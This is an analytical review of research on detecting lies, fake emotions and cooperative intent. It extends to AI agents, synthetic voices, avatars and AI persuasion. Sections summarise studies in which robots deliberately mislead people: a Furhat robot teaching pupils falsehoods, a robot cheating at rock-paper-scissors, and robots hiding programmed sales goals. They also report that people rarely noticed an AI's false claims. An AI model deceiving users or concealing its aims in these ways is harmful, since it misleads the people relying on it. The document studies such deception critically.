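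The best-known of these movements is the Duchenne smile, named after Guillaume Duchenne, a nineteenth-century French neurologist. In any smile, a cheek muscle pulls up the corners of the mouth. In a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eye also contracts, lifting the cheeks and producing crow's feet. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* sets out the case for treating this as a sign of real enjoyment. Paul Ekman held that a smile is genuine only if both muscles contract, and he and Mark Frank speculated that only about 20% of people can contract the eye muscle at will.

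Suppose they were right, and that half of all smiles are posed. If every real smile has the Duchenne marker and 20% of posed ones do, the marker will appear in 50 real smiles and 10 posed ones out of every 100 smiles. A smile with the marker would then be real 83% of the time, which is good evidence about a randomly chosen stranger. But people who can smile convincingly may be more likely to work in sales. If 60% of salespeople's posed smiles had the marker, the figure would fall to about 63%, so the marker would be less reliable for salespeople, whose smiles customers most need to judge.

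It may also be easier to fake than Ekman thought. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* describes a study that measured muscle activity with facial electrodes and found the marker in posed smiles too. Posed and spontaneous smiles differed more reliably in their strength and in how quickly they appeared and faded. Untrained observers told them apart better than chance, but not very accurately. They agreed well with the smilers about whether a smile had occurred, but much less well about whether it was spontaneous. More generally, Zloteanu and Krumhuber doubt that real emotions produce muscle movements that nobody can make on purpose.

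The eye muscle may instead show how strong an expression is. Darwin proposed that infants tighten their eyes in both intense joy and intense distress. Earlier research had supported him about smiles but largely neglected crying, according to *Darwin's Duchenne* (2013), in which Mattson, Cohn and colleagues studied crying in six-month-olds. If eye tightening also reflects intensity in adults, it could appear in a broad posed smile and be absent from a mild real one.

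### Other feigned emotions

Results for other emotions are mixed. *Recognizing Genuine From Posed Facial Expressions* cites one study in which people could distinguish genuine from posed happiness, sadness and fear in still pictures. In another, adults could do this for happiness and sadness but not for fear, and children could do it only for happiness. Failing to recognise fake sadness can be harmful, because someone may use it to get help they don't need.

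*Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* reports an experiment in which judges decided whether a face showed an emotion and whether the person felt it. They more often thought the person felt amusement, surprise, disgust or sadness when the expression was genuine, and they were better at telling genuine from posed expressions of all these emotions except sadness when the face was moving. However, they were more likely to say that a face showed surprise or sadness when the expression was posed, so a posed emotion can evidently be easier to recognise than a felt one.

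People therefore seem to have some ability to tell real feelings from fake ones, and on the more favourable figures they do this better than they detect lies. But as in lie-detection experiments, the judges knew to look for fakes.

### Frank's argument that emotions are credible

The economist Robert Frank gave a reason to expect that people can read intentions, at least to some extent. As Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank proposed that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

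Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts one of Frank's examples. Two friends consider opening a restaurant, where one would cook and the other would keep the accounts. Each could easily cheat the other, so two purely selfish people might never start the business. If each can see that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can open it and both profit. An emotion that looks irrational in the moment then benefits the person who feels it, because other people can see it and choose to trust them.

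This works only if dishonest people can't easily copy the signs. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, makes this condition more precise. In a version that Frank later used, both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player's payoff is therefore $1, plus $2 if the partner cooperates, minus $1 if the player cooperates.

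Suppose that a share q of the population is honest and cooperates with anyone who looks trustworthy, while the rest are cheats who always defect. Let a be the share of honest people who look trustworthy and b the share of cheats who do. If people meet at random and play once, their average earnings in dollars are:

honest person = 1 + 2qa − [qa + (1 − q)b]

cheat = 1 + 2qb

Honest people earn more when:

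a / b > (1 + q) / q

If half the population is honest, honest people have to look trustworthy more than three times as often as cheats, and about twice as often even if almost everyone is honest. Judges in lie-detection experiments believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a ratio of only 1.15. Repeated dealings and reputation give people other reasons to be honest, so this calculation applies only to one-off encounters.

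The difference between a and b also has to last. Manson, Gervais and Kline (*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, 2013) point out that evolution would favour any mutation that let cheats produce the signs of honesty as easily as honest people do. They allow that an arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers could still leave a population with a lot of cooperation and occasional exploitation. Frank did not expect the signs to be perfect either, but his argument fails for any person or machine that can produce them at will.

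*Emotions as strategic signals* objects instead to the game theory behind the proposal. It interprets Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, which holds that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with other cooperators. Critics reply that a player who has gained a partner's trust still benefits more by defecting. Frank can answer that guilt is useful because it stops people from defecting in that situation. Experiments are the way to find out whether people can predict such guilt in others.

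### Predicting cooperation after a conversation

In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 participants into groups of three strangers, who talked for 30 minutes knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Each participant then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

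Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two by other researchers and three of their own, covering about 700 participants and 1,370 predictions. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, meaning that the odds of predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for those who defected. If half the players cooperated and the predictors had no bias, about 60% of predictions would be correct. The odds ratio for Bond and DePaulo's average judge is 1.39.

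This is some of the best evidence that people can sense a stranger's intentions, because the players met face to face, had money at stake and had a reason to deceive one another. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who announced that they would defect. Those players' partners had all predicted this correctly, so including them would have raised the accuracy rate.

But the true effect could be much smaller. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.34 to 3.57, and an odds ratio of 1.34 would be no better than ordinary lie detection. Results also varied between experiments. The first of the three new ones, with 60 participants, found no ability (an odds ratio of 0.90), while the third found an odds ratio of 4.00. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that the first found none because its conversations involved the largest groups.

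The accurate predictions may also depend more on words than on faces. *Predicting Trustworthiness Across Cultures* describes it as well established that people who freely promise to cooperate are more likely to do so. A listener could therefore beat chance by noticing who made a clear promise and who changed the subject. Faces may also provide some information, since Manson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who smiled more while promising were more likely to keep their word than people who showed contempt. Whether the smiles were Duchenne smiles made no difference.

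A third explanation is that people expect their partner to make the same choice they do. If a friendly conversation makes both partners want to cooperate and an awkward one makes both want to defect, their choices will tend to match. People who expect a match will then be right more often than chance, even without any insight into the other person.

People can do worse than chance at choosing partners. In the experiments reported in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, participants were more likely to reject people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. This surprised the researchers, who had expected mistakes to be random.

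### The robot Nexi

Frank also worked on a 2012 study, led by the psychologist David DeSteno, to test which gestures matter. In the first experiment, 86 students talked in pairs for five minutes, either face to face or by typing messages. They then played an unannounced game in which each had four tokens, worth $1 to the owner or $2 to the partner, and guessed how many their partner would give. Those who had met in person guessed about 37% more accurately (p = .05). Both groups gave away similar numbers of tokens.

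The researchers coded 12 behaviours in the videos of the face-to-face conversations. No single behaviour predicted how many tokens people gave, but a combination of four did. The more often people touched their hands, touched their face, crossed their arms and leaned away, the fewer tokens they gave (p = .03).

That result is weak on its own. There are 495 ways to choose four behaviours from 12, and the researchers chose this set partly because it fitted the data from 42 people. They acknowledged the finding was exploratory. The comparison between conversations also doesn't isolate the effect of gestures, since people who talk in person hear each other's voices and can say more in five minutes than they could type.

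The second experiment used Nexi, a humanoid robot with a movable face, arms and hands, because a person can't reliably make some gestures while suppressing others. Sixty-four people each talked with Nexi for ten minutes. One hidden operator supplied its voice and head movements without knowing which gestures it would make, and another controlled its body. Nexi made the four suspicious gestures with 31 participants, and different gestures with about the same amount of movement with the other 33.

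Participants who saw the suspicious gestures rated Nexi as less trustworthy, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. The less they trusted it, the fewer tokens they expected from it and gave to it. They liked it as much as the other group did.

The robot experiment shows that the gestures cause distrust, which confirms only half of the first experiment's findings, although DeSteno's team treated it as confirming both halves. It can't show that the gestures indicate selfishness, because the experimenters chose Nexi's gestures and Nexi had no selfish intention for them to reveal. If anything, it shows that a designer could easily avoid arousing suspicion by leaving the gestures out. The first experiment is also limited because, as Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* notes, the students didn't know a game was coming and so had no reason to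 deceive anyone.

Manson and colleagues tested the remaining half. They had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes and then play an unannounced prisoner's dilemma, in which 66% of choices were cooperative. An assistant coded the four gestures using instructions from DeSteno. Students who made them more often were no more likely to defect (odds ratio 0.97), and the gestures didn't affect anyone's guesses. Players made a yes-or-no choice, whereas the original study let them give up to four tokens, and 15 students couldn't be fully coded because there was only one camera. Still, the experiment was larger than the original and found no sign of the effect.

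The students and two groups of video viewers also guessed who had cooperated:

| Who guessed | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The player affected by the choice | 109 of 206 | 108 |
| The third person in the conversation | 112 of 206 | 117 |
| Viewers who learned about the game after the video | 228 of 409 | 210 |
| Viewers who knew about the game beforehand | 213 of 411 | 207 |

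Only the viewers who didn't yet know about the game came close to beating chance (p = .06). The players had mostly assumed that others would do as they did, and 87% of their guesses about a partner's choice matched their own choice towards that partner. In one analysis that allowed for this, players expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits such as callousness and manipulativeness. Manson and colleagues say this supports the view that such people can be convincingly charming.

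### The game show Golden Balls

The British game show *Golden Balls*, broadcast from 2007 to 2009, provides a test with much more money at stake. In the final round, two contestants talked briefly and then each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Contestants almost always said they would split, but 46% stole.

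Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed 615 people 20 of these conversations each and paid them for accurate predictions. They were right 53.5% of the time, while guessing "split" every time would have been right about 54% of the time. Given one contestant who stole and one who split, the viewers would have rated the one who stole as more likely to steal 53% of the time, slightly worse than the 56% for the average judge of lies.

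Telling viewers the right answer after each clip did not make them more accurate. On average, they thought they had judged 56.4% of the clips correctly, which was only a little overconfident. But those who thought they had done well were no more accurate than the rest.

A machine-learning program did much better. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained it on 302 contestants and tested it on another 128. It was right 65.6% of the time and would have ranked a thief as more likely to steal than a splitter 71% of the time. The clips therefore contained information that viewers missed. The program used more than facial expressions. Two of its most consistent clues were the size of the jackpot and the contestant's age, with older contestants much less likely to steal. It also used the loudness of the voice and whether the contestant had made an explicit, unconditional promise to split. Since all the contestants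 came from one show, the program might do worse with salespeople or politicians.

In a second experiment with 597 people, the researchers flagged some clips using the program's predictions, and three out of four flags were correct. Without a flag, viewers correctly judged 40.7% of the contestants whom the program rated very likely to steal. This rose to 60.9% when the flag appeared before the clip, but only to 46.9% when it appeared afterwards, when viewers mostly kept the impression they had already formed.

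Researchers at the University of Southern California are more sceptical about reading intentions from faces. Preto (2019), in *Emotion-reading algorithms cannot predict intentions via facial expressions*, describes a study in which 700 people played a game for money while a computer tracked their expressions. Smiles were the only expressions that game events consistently provoked, and players smiled whether the outcome was good or bad, fair or unfair. Participants were fairly poor at reading one another's emotions and especially poor at noticing when someone was controlling an expression. Jonathan Gratch, who led the research, said that many expressions "have nothing to do with inner feelings" and reflect the conventions of conversation.

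This may be consistent with the *Golden Balls* result, because an expression can be a poor guide to what one person feels and still slightly improve a prediction that combines many weak clues. Gratch's findings suggest that a smile during a negotiation is weak evidence of goodwill, since people also smile when the negotiation goes badly.

Some apparent insight into strangers may come from stereotypes. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed 94 students just before they played a split-or-steal game for up to $10 a round. Another 422 people, recruited online from around the world, predicted each student's choice. Some saw a two- or three-second silent video, some saw a photograph, some learned only whether the student was male or female, and some saw only an identification number.

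Videos produced no better predictions than photographs, and neither was better than the gender label alone. In the first round, 86% of the women and 61% of the men cooperated, so the common belief that women are more cooperative was enough to beat chance. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024), in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, likewise found that facial photographs were of little use. Learning how the student and their partner had played the first round improved predictions of the second in every one of Schniter and Shields's conditions, including the one with only a number.

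## Judging honesty and identity when the face or voice is synthetic

Apart from the robot Nexi, nearly all the speakers in the experiments so far were people who appeared as themselves. When software produces the face or voice, people have to judge both whether the speaker is honest and whether it is a machine, and they can get one right and the other wrong. A customer may know that a bank's telephone agent is a machine but have no idea whether the fee it quotes is correct. Another may mistake an AI sales agent for a human and still rightly doubt what it says about the car.

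Honesty and identity are also separate questions when a person speaks through an avatar. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) describes a lawyer who joined an online court hearing in Texas in 2021 with a filter that made him look like a kitten, and who told the judge that he was not a cat. He was obviously human, but that did not show whether he was honest, because a liar could have used the same filter.

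### Lying from behind an avatar

Navajas Fernández and his colleagues tested whether more ordinary video effects make lies harder to detect. They used 160 webcam recordings from Miami University, in which 80 people each told one true and one false story about someone they knew. They made three versions of each recording with Microsoft Teams. One was the plain video. Another had smoother skin, better lighting and a virtual background. The third replaced the speaker with an animated avatar that the researchers had designed by hand to resemble that person. The voices and words were the same in all three.

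The judges were 2,000 American adults. Each watched six clips of about 40 seconds, and the speaker lied in three of them. After each clip, the judges said whether the speaker was lying, how confident they were and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. In one experiment, all six clips were of the same type. In the other, judges saw two of each type. The table shows the results, with trust and confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

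| | Plain video | Retouched video | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one type of clip | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Correct, mixed clips | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Judged true, one type of clip | 59.9% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
| Judged true, mixed clips | 59.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
| Trust, one type of clip | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Trust, mixed clips | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Confidence, one type of clip | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
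| Confidence, mixed clips | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The type of video made no significant difference to judges' overall accuracy or to the share of stories they believed. Judges could earn a bonus by getting at least five of the six clips right, and 289 did. If every judge had the same chance of about 53% of being right on each clip, about 280 would have earned the bonus, so there is no sign here that a minority were especially skilled.

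Judges trusted avatar speakers slightly less when they saw only avatars, and a good deal less when avatars appeared alongside real faces. In the mixed experiment, the gap was 0.08, about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. Confidence fell only in the mixed experiment. One participant wrote, "I immediately don't trust people who use avatars." In 2019, Jakesch and others found a similar effect with written profiles and called it the Replicant Effect. When human and AI writing appear together, readers become wary of the people they suspect of using AI.

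People trusted the avatar speakers less but did not call them liars more often. Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain this by distinguishing trust in a person from belief in a statement. They also think the avatars were not odd enough to bring judges out of the truth-default. The second explanation is doubtful because the researchers asked after every clip whether the speaker was lying, and in Levine's theory that question is itself a trigger for leaving the truth-default.

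The judges also reported paying attention to different things when they saw avatars. After the last clip, they chose up to three things that had influenced them most. With plain video, 42% chose gaze and eye contact and 30% chose facial expressions, but with avatars those figures fell to 17% and 14%. The share who chose tone and pitch of voice rose from 20% to 42%, and more people mentioned fluency and the consistency of the story. Since accuracy stayed the same, the eyes and faces had probably been of little use. They may also have helped a little, and listening more closely may have made up for losing them.

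Navajas Fernández and colleagues present the result as evidence against theories that liars give themselves away through nonverbal cues, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With plain video, judges were only about three points above chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges with picture and sound scored one point higher than judges with sound alone. An avatar that erased every visible sign of lying might therefore lower accuracy by about one point, and these experiments could reliably detect only changes of three to five. Pooling the two experiments and treating every judgment as independent puts the effect of avatars between a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 2.7, which rules out a large loss but not the small one expected from earlier research.

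The speakers also faced no consequences if a stranger disbelieved their story about a friend. They had told their lies to an ordinary webcam without knowing that an avatar would later hide them, and the judges couldn't ask them questions. Most importantly, the speakers were human, so their real voices still carried any traces of lying that a voice can carry. The experiments did not test an AI agent, whose voice and words would also be synthetic.

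### Lies told by robots

Researchers studying robots that lie have mostly asked how people feel about the deception, and less often whether they notice it. In *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) reviewed 16 human-robot interaction (HRI) studies in which a robot deliberately misled participants. The studies had 2,663 participants in total, though one supplied 1,565 of them and the smallest had 14. The effects ranged from loss of trust to greater engagement and better performance on a task. The studies measured such different outcomes that the reviewers did not attempt a meta-analysis, so there is no robot equivalent of the 54% figure for human liars.

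Esposito and colleagues use John Danaher's classification of robot deception, in which a robot can give false information about the world, misrepresent its own outward state, or hide its inner workings, including what its makers have programmed it to do. Hidden programming may matter most when a robot is trying to persuade people. A shop robot could describe every product accurately while concealing that its task is to clear old stock, so a customer would not discover the deception by checking its statements.

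Robot movement provides an unusually clear case of deception. In one study in the review, a robot was meant to keep a human opponent from guessing which of two objects it would pick up. The most successful trick was to head straight for the wrong object and then switch, but this worked mainly at first, because people adapted. They could see which object the robot finally took, so they quickly learned whether they had guessed right. Listeners seldom get such prompt feedback about what a speaker tells them.

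People may also take a robot's false statements for innocent errors. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues noted in *RoboLeaks* (2025) that people playing a game may regard a robot's deceptive action as deliberate but its false words as unintentional. In one study they reviewed, a robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors, sometimes by misreporting its move and sometimes by changing its hand after seeing its opponent's. If listeners treat false words as a malfunction, they may reject a statement without concluding that the robot, or whoever programmed it, is trying to deceive them.

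Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, came closer to testing whether people believe a lying robot. A Furhat, a robotic head with an animated face projected onto a mask, gave ten short talks, eight of them deceptive, to 22 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Japanese school. In one, the robot taught that Suriname, a tropical country in South America, is famous for its cold weather and that its people eat penguins. In others, it advertised a museum of an invented bear battle or asked the pupils to vote for it as administrator of the moon. Most pupils fell for the deceptions, and all were surprised when the researchers explained afterwards that the robot had misled them.

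Half the pupils saw the Furhat with a human face and half with an anime face. Salem and Sumi recommend the anime face, partly because they think it protects pupils from deception. The evidence that it does is weak. Sales pitches seemed more effective with the human face, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06), and only 11 pupils saw each face.

The experiment also can't show whether a robot's lies are easier or harder to detect than a person's, because no human teacher gave the same talks. Pupils have good reason to believe what they hear in a lesson arranged by their school, and most people know little about Suriname. The result does show that an artificial face and voice did not make these pupils suspicious, even though they could see that a machine was speaking.

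In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 exploratory analysis, 498 people rated short written descriptions of robots deceiving someone. Designers can learn from such ratings which deceptions people find acceptable, but not which ones people would notice, because the descriptions reveal the deception.

### Giving robots signs of lying

*RoboLeaks*, a paper from the University of Naples Federico II, suggests that designers could add signs of lying to robots that give no involuntary ones. In the proposed test, a student plays Mastermind, trying to work out a hidden sequence of coloured pegs. A Furhat robot comments on each guess and sometimes praises a bad one. In one version, it praises the student calmly. In another, it widens its eyes in apparent fear, blinks 50% more often, raises its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on certain words, pauses for up to half a second and stumbles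 over its words. In a third, it gives only accurate feedback.

Esposito and colleagues hypothesized that the nervous robot would seem more human and more transparent than the robot that lied calmly, and would lose less trust. They had not yet run the experiment.

Behavioural signs of lying, such as faster blinking, are weak cues in people because honest speakers show them too. They could be far more reliable in a robot. A designer could make the robot blink faster whenever it lied and at no other time, and a user who knew the rule could then catch every lie. But a company that wanted to deceive its customers would leave this signal out.

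The software must also detect when the robot is lying. That is easy with praise the experimenters have scripted, but much harder when a language model produces a false statement that nobody planned, because the program may not mark it as false. The robot would then make the statement with a steady gaze, and a user who had learned to look for nervousness might believe it more readily.

The proposal's aims also conflict somewhat. A robot that seems embarrassed by its white lies may be more transparent but also more endearing. If people forgive it more easily, as Esposito and colleagues predict, the signs of lying could preserve their trust while the robot continues to mislead them.

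### Recognising AI in conversation

It is easier to study whether people can tell they are dealing with a machine, because researchers always know the right answer. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 participants into 471 groups of three, which worked together by text chat. The groups wrote something creative, discussed an ethical dilemma or ranked items for survival. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two AI agents that the researchers had told to be either supportive or contrary. The participants did not know that some teammates were AI, and the researchers asked them only after the task whether each teammate had been human or AI.

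| | Judged to be AI | Judged to be human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates (685 judgments) | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Human teammates (887 judgments) | 28% | 56% | 17% |

Participants judged human teammates to be AI almost as often as they judged AI teammates to be AI. Their d', which measures how well they told the two apart, was 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). Given one AI and one human teammate, someone with that d' would pick out the AI about 53% of the time. Even at the top of the interval, the figure would be 57%, roughly how often the average judge picks out the lie when given one lie and one truth.

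Yan and colleagues also calculated a d' for each participant and concluded that everyone was about equally bad at spotting AI. But each person judged only two teammates, which is too few to support that conclusion. If a few people were good at spotting AI, the data couldn't distinguish them from people who had guessed right twice. A more informative result is that people who knew more about AI did no better on average, at least among the 349 whose knowledge the researchers tested.

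Participants did rate the AI agents as slightly less human than their human teammates, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale. The difference was statistically significant but too small to help them say whether a teammate was an AI. Trust depended more on how a teammate behaved. Supportive agents scored 5.57 for trust and contrary ones 4.87, while the human teammates averaged 5.47. Participants therefore trusted supportive agents, which they did not know were AI, at least as much as a typical human teammate.

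People who thought a teammate was AI wrote that it was fast, repeated itself, seemed to follow a script or kept disagreeing. These impressions had little to do with which teammates were AI. Yet the conversations did contain useful clues, because when Yan and colleagues gave a computer the measurable features of each teammate's messages, it could separate the AI agents from the humans very accurately.

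Hartwig and Bond found that people use cues to lying fairly sensibly but that the cues themselves are poor. With AI teammates, the problem was almost the reverse: good cues were available, but people relied on the wrong ones. Better habits or better software could therefore help much more with identity than with honesty. This advantage may not last, though, because developers can change the cues. If fast replies make people suspicious, an agent can be made to wait a few seconds before answering.

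### Synthetic voices

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human from AI voices in the openings of scam calls. Two American men and two commercial AI voices read four scripts, about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. They read them both calmly and urgently, which gave 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time. Most of them thought they were hearing a person in six of the eight AI clips, and AI in five of the eight human clips.

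With equal numbers of human and AI clips, accuracy of 37.5% implies a d' of about −0.64 or lower, not the near-zero value that Bhatti and colleagues report. This means the listeners noticed a difference between the voices and drew the wrong conclusion from it, whereas a d' near zero would suggest they were guessing. The most likely reason is the choice of speakers, since two amateurs reading a fraudster's lines from a page may well have sounded more artificial than good software. With different speakers, accuracy could easily have been at or above chance, so the study is better evidence about why people make mistakes than about how often they make them.

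The listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotional expression to tell human voices from AI ones. But the researchers had written the same "ums", pauses and repetitions into the scripts for both, so these were no help in distinguishing them. A fraudster can also write them into an AI voice's script. The listeners were moderately or highly confident in many of their wrong answers, much as people are when they misjudge whether someone is lying.

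A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, concluded that people's ability to detect deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings that imitate real ones) is inconsistent and often too poor to rely on. Most experiments on voices, however, have used short, neutral sentences. A real scam call also gives the listener a story to check and a number to call back, which may be more useful than the sound of the voice.

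### Avatars on video

People do better with video, at least in the most favourable conditions. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the avatar company HeyGen, describes a test in which three annotators each watched 18 pairs of videos. One video in each pair was a genuine recording of a person and the other was HeyGen's imitation. The annotators picked the real one 77.8% of the time. HeyGen has an interest in showing that its avatars look real, so its finding that people could usually tell is more credible.

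A majority vote of the three annotators would have been right about 17 of the 18 pairs. HeyGen emphasises that at least one annotator chose the wrong video in 11 pairs, but the annotators made only 12 mistakes in all, so only one pair can have fooled two of them. The imitations evidently still had flaws that most of the annotators could see in nearly every pair.

Picking the right video 77.8% of the time corresponds to a d' of about 1.1, more than five times the d' for detecting lies. But the task was much easier than anything a user would face, because the annotators were trained to assess videos, knew that one of each pair was fake, and could compare it directly with the real person. With only 54 judgments, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

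Someone on a video call sees one face and has nothing to compare it with. If the same d' applied there and the viewer had no bias, they would classify about 70% of avatars and 70% of real people correctly. If 50 of every 1,000 callers were avatars, the viewer would spot about 35 of them and wrongly suspect about 280 real people, so only about one in nine suspicions would be correct.

HeyGen tested recordings, and live avatars may be easier or harder to spot than recorded ones. A system that must respond immediately has less time to perfect each frame, and the user can ask it to do something difficult, such as turning its head or passing a hand in front of its face. But the picture on a video call is often small and blurry, and few people join a call looking for a fake.

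Some of the old signs that a video is synthetic have already disappeared. HeyGen's avatars scored higher than genuine recordings (8.97 versus 7.93) on an automatic measure of how well the lips match the sound, so people who look for poor lip-sync could suspect the real person.

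## What a voice, a face or a body adds to persuasion

An avatar can influence people even when they know it is synthetic. But a chatbot with no face or voice can influence them too, so an avatar's appearance matters only to the extent that it makes the words more persuasive.

### How well AI persuades by text alone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with either a leading AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved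 it.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them another eight hours to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. After this practice, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

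AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the researchers changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims on its own.

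On a 100-point scale, participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted version. It moved their opinions 4.2 points less, however, so the AI evidently did not persuade people by seeming human.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, even though they had only the words to judge and no face or voice to mislead them. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

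*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that talking with an AI by text changed opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a single AI-written message. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the newer experiments, they found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

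Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that typing may have put the humans at a disadvantage, since a canvasser's rapport with people might count for more in person. But the recent studies they cite give this idea little support. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. Another found that high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

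### Talking avatars and chatbots

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an avatar adds to persuasion. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each talked aloud with a different animated character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, everyone chose between pairs of pictured products in four categories, such as shampoo and snacks. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging.

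The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had ordinary personas, similar instructions and the same facts. After adjusting for earlier choices and personal characteristics, people who talked with the woman chose on average 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The other three characters also led people to choose more of these products than the chatbot did, and the four characters' results did not differ significantly from one another.

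This experiment can't show whether the face made the difference. The avatar group saw a face, heard a voice and spoke instead of typing, and any of these could have influenced their choices. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn make the same point. The choices were also hypothetical, because nobody bought or received a product. None of the conversations changed how much people were willing to donate to a climate cause.

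The chatbot was also a weak comparison. People who used it chose almost as many low-packaging products as people who had no conversation, with a difference of 0.002. It had instructions to keep its turns short and give most of its figures only if asked, so it could hardly have given people as many facts as Hackenburg's AI did. The result therefore shows only that a talking avatar can beat a chatbot that doesn't persuade people.

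Participants rated the unnamed woman and the chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 on a seven-point scale, and almost equally trustworthy, so the avatar did not work by seeming more honest either. Speaking aloud may have held participants' attention better or made them feel more committed to what they had said, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

About half the participants returned two months later, and some had repeated their conversation in the meantime. Only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. The whale did not significantly outperform the other characters, so this is only weak evidence that an unusual speaker is more memorable.

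*Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for avatars. In the study, 92 people each talked with an AI system for about seven to ten minutes. For three-quarters of them, the AI used details of their life and hopes to play a version of them 30 years older. Some typed to this older self, some heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and some saw it as a talking avatar. The rest spoke to an AI that had a neutral voice and didn't play their older self.

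All three versions of the older self made people feel more connected to their future than the neutral AI did. The adjusted gains were 0.76 for voice, 0.74 for the avatar and 0.60 for text, and did not differ significantly. People also rated the three versions about equally persuasive. The avatar seemed slightly less realistic than the text version (5.41 against 5.71), but this difference could easily be chance.

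The two studies may not disagree. With 23 people in each group, Albrecht and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The avatar's advantage over the chatbot in the shopping experiment works out at about 0.4, which a study with such small groups would miss nearly three times out of four. The text version in *Future You* also displayed a portrait of the participant as an older person, so it did not test text without a face. The outcomes differed too, since *Future You* measured how close people felt to their future selves and the shopping experiment measured which shampoo they chose.

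### Speech and text

Studies that compare speech with text have produced conflicting results. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), 212 people talked or typed to an assistant that recommended a camera. A voice with prosody (the pattern of pitch, rhythm and emphasis in speech) suited to what the listener already knew gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did. People also found that voice more human and more personal, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the effect.

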